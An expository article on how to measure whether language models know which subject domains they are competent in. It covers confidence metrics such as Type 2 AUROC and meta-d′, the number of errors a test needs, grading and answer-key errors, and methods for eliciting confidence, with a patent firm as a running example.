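# Measuring whether language models know which domains they are competent in

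## What it means for a model to know where it is competent

Large language models will answer questions in nearly any subject, but they do much better in some subjects than in others. Researchers studying domain self-knowledge test whether a model can report those differences, both by signaling doubt about the answers it gets wrong and by describing strengths and weaknesses that match its test results. A domain is a group of questions that share a subject or a skill, and whoever runs the test sets its boundaries.

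Suppose a small patent firm puts legal and physics questions to the same model, which gets 90% of the legal questions right and 60% of the physics questions. The firm doesn't have time to check every answer, so someone has to choose which ones to look up. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) say that one reason for wanting a model to report its uncertainty is that people could then focus on checking the answers it flags as unreliable.

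### Single answers, domains and the overall level

It would help the firm to know that this particular answer is probably wrong, that the model is weaker in physics than in law, or how accurate the model is overall (75%, if the two kinds of question are equally common). Providing each of these takes a different ability, as a few invented reporting habits can show.

| Reporting habit | Law (90% right) | Physics (60% right) | What the firm can learn |
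|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure every time | 75% | 75% | The overall level |
| One figure per domain, too low | 60% | 30% | The gap between law and physics |
| Very high figure that dips slightly on errors | 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 100% if right, 99% if wrong | Which answers are wrong |

In an example from Servajean and Servajean, a model reports 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong. A firm that noticed this pattern could catch every error. But the model's average confidence would be 99.9% in law and 99.6% in physics, which is far too high in both and reflects almost none of the 30-point gap in accuracy between them.

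A model may also give every answer in a domain the same confidence. This habit is not in the table, and it causes more trouble than those that are because it looks like success. Suppose the model states 90% for every legal answer and 60% for every physics answer, and these figures match its accuracy in each domain and overall. If we pool equal numbers of legal and physics answers and draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This probability is the Type 2 AUROC, a common measure for which 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Within physics alone, it is exactly 0.5. A firm using the model would know to check the physics answers, but it couldn't use the model's confidence to decide which ones to check first.

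Real models show similar splits. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and compared the estimates with scored answers. The average miss across subjects is the level error, and what remains after removing that average is the shape error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a level error of less than one percentage point but a shape error of 19.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated itself by 68 points on average, but its shape error was only 10.3 points.

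The level errors are hard to dispute, but the shape errors need more care. Each test session had only 50 questions across the 20 subjects, so the "true" accuracy in a subject could rest on two or three answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also answered 92.8% of its questions correctly, which leaves few real differences between subjects to get wrong, so its low shape error is weak evidence that it knows its weak spots. Another result from Yin and colleagues is stronger evidence that a profile can score well without containing any information about domains. They tried to reconstruct each model's accuracies from simulated user feedback, and for 14 of the 18 models, giving every subject the same number came closer to the truth than four methods that estimated each subject separately.

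A model may also be able to tell which of its answers are correct in one domain but not in another. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on MMLU questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a respectable Type 2 AUROC of .712 over all questions, but it scored .889 on applied and professional subjects and .485, no better than chance, in natural science. Cacioli treats such single-model profiles as exploratory, because they barely reproduce across random halves of the questions, and this run covered only 981 of the 1,500 questions. However, the uncertainty intervals for those two domains do not overlap. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also warns that aggregate figures can hide differences between domains, based on four other models, all of whose confidence was least informative in science and technology.

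### Answering, and judging the answer

Psychologists deal with this by separating two tasks. The Type 1 task is answering the question. The Type 2 task is judging whether one's own answer is right, usually by stating a confidence. (The names have nothing to do with Type I and Type II errors in statistics.) In one of Servajean and Servajean's experiments, GPT-5 and two other models read a sentence, decided whether its sentiment was positive or negative, and then rated how likely that decision was to be correct. The researchers scored the decision against a human label, and the rating against whether the decision was correct. A wrong answer given with low confidence is a failure at Type 1 and a success at Type 2.

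Performance on the Type 2 task has several parts. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out the terms that most later work uses for them.

*Bias* is a general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive number means overconfidence. A student who leaves every exam expecting 80% but gets 60% has a bias of 20 points.

*Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the same student pencils a dot beside each answer they feel unsure about, and nearly all the mistakes turn out to have dots. The student has high sensitivity but still expects a score 20 points too high.

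*Efficiency* is sensitivity relative to what performance on the Type 1 task makes possible. Suppose two witnesses try to pick faces out of a set of photographs, and one saw the people in daylight while the other saw them at dusk. The dusk witness will make more mistakes and will also be worse at judging which choices to trust, because the choice and the confidence both depend on the same blurred view. This lower sensitivity comes from the poor view, not from a failure of self-knowledge. Efficiency measures how much of what a witness did see goes into the confidence. Fleming and Lau describe the limiting case, in which someone performs at chance and nothing could distinguish the correct answers from the errors, because the correct answers are only luck.

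This last distinction matters to the patent firm. If the model's confidence is less informative in physics, the cause may be that the model is worse at physics or that it makes poor use of the information it has. Sensitivity is all someone needs to choose what to check today, but improving the model's self-assessment requires knowing the cause. For two-choice tasks, the usual tool for this is the M-ratio, which compares a quantity called meta-d′ with ordinary task performance.

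All three measures need many answers, each with its own confidence, because a single self-rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates their own memory from 1 to 10 and then does worse than the rating suggests. The person may be reluctant to admit to a poor memory (bias) or unaware of how poor it is (sensitivity). Fleming and Lau apply this to a study by Kruger and Dunning, in which the worst performers overrated themselves most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that being incompetent makes people unable to notice their own incompetence, but poor performers would give noisier judgments even with ordinary insight. The same ambiguity arises when a model claims to be strong in physics and turns out to be mediocre.

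### Where the measures come from

Much of this approach comes from the study of memory. People often feel sure that they know something they cannot recall, and Hart (1965) studied this feeling in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the procedure. Participants first try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they cannot answer, they predict whether they would recognise the answer, and a multiple-choice test then checks the prediction. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the feeling was a fairly accurate indicator of what was in memory.

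Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, propose a general framework with two levels: an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta-level receives information from the object level (monitoring) and sends instructions back (control). A student who stops revising a word because it feels learned is doing both, and can do either badly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, but they recalled 49% of the items.

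Monitoring proved difficult to measure. In 1984 Nelson recommended a rank correlation called gamma, and said that a measure of how well people monitor their memory should have no built-in link to how good their memory is. Gamma became widely used. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) cites a count in which half of 64 articles on metacognition from 2000 to 2008 followed Nelson's advice. But gamma shifts with bias. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case for correlations of this kind, a person so modest that they rate every answer as low confidence. Because the ratings never vary, the correlation can't show whether the person could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

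This mattered because psychologists wanted to compare groups, such as patients with healthy people or older adults with younger ones. If the patients remember less, or are just more cautious, a measure that combines memory, caution and insight can wrongly indicate that they have lost insight.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar and sonar, measures how well an operator can tell a vessel from noise, written d′, separately from how readily the operator reports a vessel, known as bias. Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner extended the theory to Type 2 judgments in 1959, but a satisfactory measure took another half-century. In 2001 Kunimoto and colleagues applied the d′ formula directly to confidence, counting a confident right answer as a hit and a confident wrong answer as a false alarm. The formula assumes that evidence follows bell-shaped distributions. Barrett and colleagues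 show that, on the standard model, the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not, so the result still changes with bias. The Type 2 AUROC avoids this assumption but rises and falls with performance on the Type 1 task. In 2012 Maniscalco and Lau published meta-d′, which measures confidence judgments against those of an ideal observer. Barrett and colleagues tested it on simulated observers and found it stable except in fairly extreme cases.

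### Knowing as tracking

These measures fit a modest sense of "know", in which a model knows where it is competent if its reports track its measured performance. This definition neither requires nor rules out feelings of doubt or certainty accompanying the reports.

Psychologists came to treat human reports in much the same way. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers took what they saw through it as fact, whereas a specialist in optics examines the telescope itself to find out where its image is accurate and where it is distorted. Nelson and Narens likewise treat what people report about their own minds as data to explain, and check it against behaviour. Fleming and Lau warn against using sensitivity scores to judge whether someone has conscious experience. Someone having a vivid hallucination may be confidently wrong about what is in front of them, and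 so score low on sensitivity even though their experience is vivid.

The caution is useful for language models. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of metacognition for these systems and report mixed results on most of the abilities that go by the name. They also record the view that apparent self-assessment only replicates patterns in the training data, which could be true even of a model whose confidence tracks its errors very well. A model's self-report may also track its performance without being specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises this possibility by arguing that what models say about themselves is generic.

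How well a model's reports track its competence also depends on how the model is asked. Cacioli compared 20 models on two kinds of report. On one set of questions, the models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and on another, they gave a confidence from 0 to 100. How well a model did on one kind of report had no relation to how well it did on the other (a rank correlation of .00). A claim that a model knows its limits in physics therefore describes a result obtained with particular questions and a particular form of report.

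A model's confidence might reflect only fluency, meaning how readily the words of the answer came. Some may object that counting this as knowledge of its own competence sets the bar too low, but the same objection would rule out much of human self-knowledge, because human feelings of knowing seem to work in a similar way. Koriat (1993) argued in *How Do We Know That We Know?* that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily, because they have no privileged monitor that looks up whether the answer is in memory.

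There is also some evidence that models' stated confidence depends on more than fluency. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of Google's Gemma 3 27B and two other open models. When they copied Gemma's internal state from just after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence trial, leaving the question and answer unchanged, the stated confidence fell. Those internal states also explained a substantial part of the stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. They interpret this as a sign that the model evaluates its answer in a richer way. However, the finding concerns where the confidence comes from, and the additional information need not make it more accurate.

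If low confidence reliably marks the wrong physics answers, the patent firm can use it, even if the confidence comes from fluency. The objection still raises a concern about when confidence will stop tracking correctness. Fluency is a good cue when knowledge makes an answer come easily, but Koriat notes that other sources of ease can produce illusions of memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes a similar error in hurried reasoning, where people overlook a relevant detail and take the ease of their response as a sign that it is correct. A standard textbook problem with one condition quietly changed could have the same effect on a model, which would easily produce the familiar but wrong solution and report high confidence in it.

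## Choosing domains, questions and a way of grading answers

To find out whether low confidence indicates that a model's physics answer is wrong, the patent firm has to give the model physics questions with known answers and grade its responses. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because they later look like facts about the model.

### Dividing questions into domains

It is easiest to divide questions by school subject, because many tests are already sorted that way. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. A tester can also group questions by skill, such as recalling a fact or reasoning through a proof, or by the work a system will do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divided the questions in *AA-Omniscience* by kind of work. They chose six domains, including law, health and software engineering, partly because these account for 44% of US wages.

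These divisions overlap. A question about patenting a chemical process belongs to law or chemistry, depending on who sorts it. For the 33-model study, Cacioli sorted 56 MMLU subjects into six bins. Some bins were fields, such as natural science, and others were skills, such as formal reasoning. Cacioli left out college medicine because it fit two bins.

These decisions affect the results, so it is best to make them before seeing any results, and then to report every domain. Early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, also by Cacioli, named arts and literature as the domain where confidence was most informative for all four models, but this was true only among the four domains listed. Once Cacioli added pop culture and sports, arts and literature came first for none of the models.

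A tester can check whether a domain is more than a label by comparing models' results across its subjects. If the domain reflects something about how models judge their answers, a model that is unusually good at spotting its errors in one subject should also tend to be good at it in the domain's other subjects, and less so in subjects outside the domain. In the 33-model study, Cacioli calculated each model's Type 2 AUROC in each MMLU subject, then correlated the subjects with one another across models. The average correlation was .173 both within and between domains.

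The bins could still be meaningful. With 1,500 questions spread over 56 subjects, each model answered about 27 per subject, and a strong model might get two or three of those wrong. Scores based on so few errors are mostly noise, which pushes all the correlations towards zero and could hide a real difference. But the finding gives the patent firm no reason to think that a good result for "applied and professional" subjects, which include accounting and medicine, carries over to patent law, so the firm should test the model on patent questions.

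### How many wrong answers a test needs

The firm may need more than 250 questions in each domain. The Type 2 AUROC compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones, so if the model gets 230 right, the result depends heavily on its confidence in the other 20.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. They wrote for radiologists, who want to know how well ratings of scans separate diseased patients from healthy ones, but the mathematics is the same. If A is the AUROC, R the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, the standard error is the square root of

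[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Q₁ is the chance that two random right answers both got higher confidence than a random wrong one. Q₂ is the chance that one random right answer got higher confidence than two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), which are .600 and .643 for an AUROC of .75. With 230 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the numerator is 10.30 and the denominator is 4,600, so the standard error is about .047. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about .66 to .84, and is about .19 wide.

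| Wrong answers out of 250 | Standard error at an AUROC of .75 | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .089 | .35 |
| 10 | .064 | .25 |
| 20 | .047 | .19 |
| 50 | .034 | .13 |
| 125 | .031 | .12 |

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the approximation assumes that confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones. Models often show the opposite pattern, giving nearly all their right answers a confidence close to 100. We can allow for this by applying the formula to doubt instead of confidence, so that the wrong answers have the higher and more varied scores. With 20 errors, the standard error then rises to .065 and the interval is about .25 wide. In Cacioli's 33-model study, five model-domain pairs had exactly 250 questions and 20 errors. Cacioli resampled the answers to estimate their intervals, which were between .12 and .29 wide.

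Comparing two domains takes far more errors. Suppose the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of .05 between two domains like the one above, at the usual 5% significance level. The gap must be 2.8 times its standard error, so that standard error can be at most .018. Both domains contribute to it, so each domain's standard error can be at most about .0126. This is a little over a quarter of .047, and because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, the firm needs 14 times as many answers. Each domain would then need about 280 errors, or over 500 on the more cautious calculation. At the same error rate, 280 errors take 3,500 questions, and only one of Cacioli's six MMLU bins has that many.

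### When a model makes too few mistakes

Better models make fewer errors on old tests, which leaves less evidence about their self-knowledge. Across the 198 combinations of model and domain in Cacioli's study, the median number of errors was 20, and 28 combinations had fewer than 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 8 of 250 humanities questions wrong. Its AUROC on those 250 questions was .704, with an interval from .42 to .94, so its confidence could be anywhere from useless to excellent at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

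A narrow interval can mislead too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance-level score in natural science is based on seven errors, yet its interval runs only from .47 to .50, probably because the model gave all seven errors its top confidence. Resampling seven identical values always produces the same seven values, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how confident the model would be in its next error. An eighth error with lower confidence than any right answer would raise the AUROC to about .55.

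Harder questions are the most direct remedy. If the model got half of them wrong, the firm could detect the same .05 gap with about 1,500 questions per domain instead of 3,500. Jackson and colleagues built a set of 6,000 difficult questions by having an AI agent write them from authoritative sources and then testing them on models from many labs. When they released it in November 2025, the best models got 39% right. But very hard questions may not resemble the firm's work, and screening them against existing models can distort comparisons between domains. If screening removes more easy questions in law than in physics, that alone will make models look weaker in law.

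The firm can also pool errors across models or subjects. Cacioli combined results from all 33 models to rank the domains. This ranking is more precise, but it describes models in general rather than the one the firm uses. The firm can instead pool several subjects for its own model, computing the AUROC within each subject before averaging so that differences between subjects don't inflate it. Asking the same questions again adds very little information. When Cacioli reran the model GLM-5 on 598 questions three months later, 98.5% of its answers had the same result, right or wrong.

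A tester can also select questions adaptively, using other models' results and the answers so far from the model being tested to predict which questions it has an even chance of getting wrong, and asking more of those. The tester has to select questions using predictions made before the model answers them, because keeping only the questions it failed would leave no right answers for comparison. The tester also has to weight the results to match the mix of questions that the system will get in use, because otherwise they would apply only to the hardest part of the domain.

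### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Leaked questions make the shortage of errors worse. A model trained on a question and its answer will tend to get it right with high confidence, so if the physics questions leaked and the legal ones didn't, the model will look stronger in physics than it is. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which re-examines a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, warns that the test was plausibly in the training data of the systems being evaluated.

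Leaks are hard to detect from scores alone. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that when a model does better on one benchmark than its results elsewhere suggest, the cause may be a leak or specialisation. This is a problem for anyone studying domains, because specialisation is what they want to measure. It is safer to write new questions and keep them private. The questions can be about old facts, since the test is whether the model knows them.

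Errors in the answer key can make a model look much worse at recognising its mistakes, because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. Suppose a model makes 12 real errors on 250 questions and has a true AUROC of .80. If the key is wrong on five questions (2%) that the model got right, 17 answers count as errors. The five false errors have the same high confidence as other right answers, so they score about .50 on average and pull the AUROC down to .71.

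Item response theory can help find wrong answer keys. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. If strong models fail a question that weaker ones pass, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied an indicator of this kind to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the others. Some errors came from older datasets that were copied into the benchmarks without being checked.

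People should still make the final decision, or the answer key will drift towards the models' own answers. For the 4,917 items in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a panel of models flagged suspicious cases and human experts ruled on them, using a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. The study also suggests giving experts a random sample of unflagged items, which could reveal errors that the models share. Translated tests need particular care. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers found that fewer than half of the questions they sampled from one Icelandic test were free of factual or linguistic errors.

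### A grading error that became a finding

Even with a correct answer key, a grader has to decide whether a response matches it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset that lists several accepted answers for each question. A program marked a response as correct if it was identical to an accepted answer or at least 85% similar. A long response could contain the right answer and still be marked wrong, because the extra text made it less similar to the accepted answer.

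*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) had earlier used the same kind of grader on three of the same models and reported a human check of 1,200 of its decisions. The grader accepted few wrong answers (1.3%) but rejected 30.1% of the correct ones. Cacioli gave this rate for all the models together and argued that it did no harm, because a question would draw the same wordy answer at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). This is reasonable when comparing one model at several temperatures, but not when comparing different models, because some are wordier than others.

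The grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because of the length of their answers.

These missed answers helped produce the headline claim of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Mistral 7B had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) and seemingly the most informative confidence, while Gemma 2 9B had the highest accuracy (60.0%) and the least informative confidence. On both question collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, ranking the four models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Cacioli had cautiously suggested that better models might make subtler errors, but had taken the pattern itself to be real.

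Cacioli then corrected the grader so that it also marked responses correct if they contained an accepted answer. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness went from −1.00 to −.80 on TriviaQA and to .00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of .80 or more in either direction arises by chance a third of the time, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. Mistral's informativeness scores fell by 37% to 48% in the four domains first reported, while those of the base Llama 3 8B model changed by less than 10%.

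Other findings held after the correction, including that informativeness differs between domains, and one became stronger. Keeping only the half of a model's answers with the highest confidence raises accuracy, and in the corrected results, ranking the models by this gain gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how informative their confidence was.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain how bad grading can make a confidence measure look better. If a grader makes mistakes at random, the AUROC moves towards .5, but no measure gains an unfair advantage. If the grader and the confidence measure both depend on something else, such as length, they can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are correct. For example, a grader that fails long answers will make any measure that gives long answers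 low confidence look good. In their experiments, counting the characters in an answer competed well with real measures of uncertainty when the grader relied on overlapping words, but came last when a language model did the grading.

The corrected TriviaQA results still contain grading errors. In a further human check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers the new grader rejected were correct, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli therefore advises caution about small differences in the models' rankings.

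### Checking the grader

The patent firm can check the grader by having people re-mark a sample of answers from every model it compares. They shouldn't see the grader's decision, the model's name or its confidence, any of which could sway them. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of models' self-assessment, one of the researchers checked 420 automatic labels without seeing the automatic scores and disagreed with 42 of them. Five people marked another 600 items and all agreed on 85.5% of them. Because human markers can also disagree with each other, the firm should have more than one person look at doubtful cases.

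Most of the checking should go into answers that the grader rejected, since Cacioli's first check found few false matches. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) used a similar shortcut on 455 TriviaQA questions. The researchers did not review responses to the 256 questions where every system's response contained an accepted answer, and they marked the responses to the other 199 by hand. The firm should still check some responses that the grader accepted, because a response that lists several guesses may include the right one.

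For each model, the firm then calculates the share of correct answers the grader missed and the share of wrong answers it accepted. About 50 correct answers per model are enough to detect a difference as large as 53% versus 26%. If the rates differ between models, the firm should fix the grader and check it again on new answers.

It then has to do the same for each domain, because a grader may be accurate on short numerical answers in physics but inaccurate on legal answers that need a sentence. With four models and six domains, 50 correct answers for each combination of model and domain comes to 1,200. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the grading method can change the measured gap between groups of questions. On a translated version of MMLU, ten models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions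 than on Hindi ones when a program looked for an exact match. When a language model graded the same answers, the gap was 3.8 points.

Retraining a model can change how it writes, so the grading method needs to be checked on each new version. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small Gemma model switched after training from writing "Answer: C" to writing a lowercase letter followed by the text of the answer. A control version mostly wrote long explanations, and the researchers could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 responses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a grader that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, which penalised models for explaining why the other options were wrong. On one test, this created a false gain of 29.8 percentage points for a newly trained model.

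Language models are often better graders than simple matching programs. Santilli and colleagues compared seven grading methods with human judgments of 450 answers and found that language models agreed best with people. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), seven language models each graded at least 96.7% of 330 test cases correctly, against 63.3% for a rule-based program. But an audit in the same study found that some grades were based on only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model to grade answers and to estimate confidence in them, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide and make the confidence estimates look more accurate than they are.

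## Getting a confidence report for each answer

With a reliable grader in place, the patent firm needs a confidence to go with each answer. Testers get one in five main ways.

| Method | What the tester records | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A figure such as 85 out of 100 | A few more tokens of output |
| Words of likelihood | A phrase such as "almost certain" | The same, or a second request |
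| Token probability | The probability the model gave to its own answer | None, if the provider releases it |
| Repeated samples | The share of attempts that gave the same answer | One full answer per attempt |
| Keep, withdraw or bet | A yes-or-no choice | One or two short requests |

### Asking for a number or a phrase

A confidence number stated by the model is the easiest report to collect. In Cacioli's 33-model study, models were prompted for a letter from A to D and then a confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain). Each question went into a fresh conversation, so earlier questions couldn't influence the reply.

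The labels on the scale affect what a tester can calculate from it. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would give a pure guess a confidence of 0, but a pure guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so the model would look underconfident. This doesn't affect the Type 2 AUROC, which uses only the order of the confidences. But if the firm wants to measure bias, it should ask for the percentage chance that the answer is correct.

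Models also use very little of the confidence scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. A firm that wanted to check the least trustworthy answers first could not use these scores to rank that 68.4%.

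Dai and Wang then tried a 0–20 scale instead of 0–100. The M-ratio rose by .03 to .08 for all seven models (the original six and a smaller one). GPT-5.2 went from .92 to .95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from .82 to .89. A 0–5 scale did worse than 0–20 for every model.

They recommend the 0–20 scale, but they calculated M-ratio with what is essentially the 2001 method of Kunimoto and colleagues, not the standard one. They counted replies above a cutoff (90% or 95% of the way up the scale) as confident. This method's results change with bias, and a new scale can easily change bias. With the 90% cutoff, ten possible replies count as confident on the 0–100 scale (91 to 100) but only two on the 0–20 scale (19 and 20). Some of the gain could therefore come from models using the top of the shorter scale differently. Calibration also improved for all six main models, but that doesn't show higher sensitivity.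 The firm can settle this for its own model by running the same questions with both scales and comparing the AUROCs.

Unusual scales don't stop models from giving round numbers. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's replies were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the range.

Phrases are hard to convert to numbers, because "likely" could mean 60% or 85%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "no chance" to "almost certain", each tied to a range of ten percentage points. They asked for the rating in a second request, which showed the model the question, the options and the answer it had given. A separate request keeps the rating from affecting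 the answer, but it doubles the number of requests. With only ten phrases, many answers also get the same rating.

### Reading confidence from the answers themselves

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability of the option the model picked just after "Answer:". Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on factual questions with four options, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .90. The model's confidence phrases separated them less well.

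The raw probabilities were much too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant on a separate set of questions so that confidence matches accuracy. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 98% into 72% on a question with two options. They say that the correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but this is strictly true only with two options. With four, scaling can raise the confidence of an answer with one close rival above that of an answer with three more distant ones, so it is worth calculating the AUROC before and after scaling.

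Answers of more than one token need another step. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens would make every long answer look doubtful, so *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses an average of their logarithms:

(1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_L | t₁, …, t_(L−1))]

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of .9, .8 and .5. Their product is .36, but the average logarithm is −.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of .71.

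This correction also means that adding three completely predictable tokens before the same answer raises the typical probability from .71 to .84, although the answer is no more likely to be right. Cacioli accepts that the measure partly reflects fluency. It still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between .76 and .85 for the four models on TriviaQA after the grading correction. But a typical token probability of .71 does not mean a 71% chance of being right, so the firm couldn't use it to measure bias without recalibrating it first.

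Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The tester asks the same question several times in separate conversations, with the temperature set above zero so that the answers can vary, and takes the share that agree with the answer being judged. If seven of ten attempts give option B, the confidence in B is 70%. If the model's long-run share is 70%, the standard error with ten attempts is about 14 percentage points, and halving it takes 40 attempts. For open-ended answers, someone also has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same, which brings back the problems of grading. The method's main weakness is that a model with a firm misconception about patent law will give the same wrong answer every time, so its measured confidence will be high however many attempts the tester makes.

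### Letting the model keep, withdraw or bet

A tester can also have the model make a choice instead of rating its confidence. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave the model two choices after each multiple-choice answer. It could keep the answer or withdraw it, and it could bet on being right or decline the bet. This approach comes from memory research in which people decide whether to volunteer an answer or hold it back.

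The basic score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. If a model withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the score is .30. With only two possible replies, the AUROC is (1 + score) / 2, or .65 here.

The model's choice to answer or decline is close to what the firm wants, but it only shows which side of some threshold the model's confidence is on. The tester doesn't know where that threshold is, and it can move with the prompt's wording. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its corrected token probability was about 77%, but a less alarming prompt could well have lowered that threshold.

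The stakes of a bet can set how confident a model should be before accepting it. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $1, accepting makes money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer costs $9, the chance has to be above 90%. By repeating the offer at different stakes, a tester could work out roughly how confident the model is, but this takes many more requests and assumes the model is not unusually cautious or reckless.

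Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold more directly. They told models to decline a question if they were less than, say, 70% confident, and repeated the questions with thresholds from 0 to 100%. The prompt they used for GPT-4o didn't work for the open model Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that Gemma couldn't follow the instruction.

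### Before, during and after the attempt

All these methods can produce a confidence report after the model answers, and some can also produce one before. A prediction made beforehand could save the firm the cost of an attempt that would fail. It is also a different judgment, because there is no answer yet to assess.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the percentage chance that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task in hidden text before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's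 Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and higher AUROCs.

In a second experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row and had to accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

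GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money. Its AUROC did not improve, however, so it had become more cautious but no better at picking the contracts it could complete. The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported, so the losses came mostly from those chances being too high.

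The choice of tasks limits what we can learn about self-knowledge from this experiment. For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

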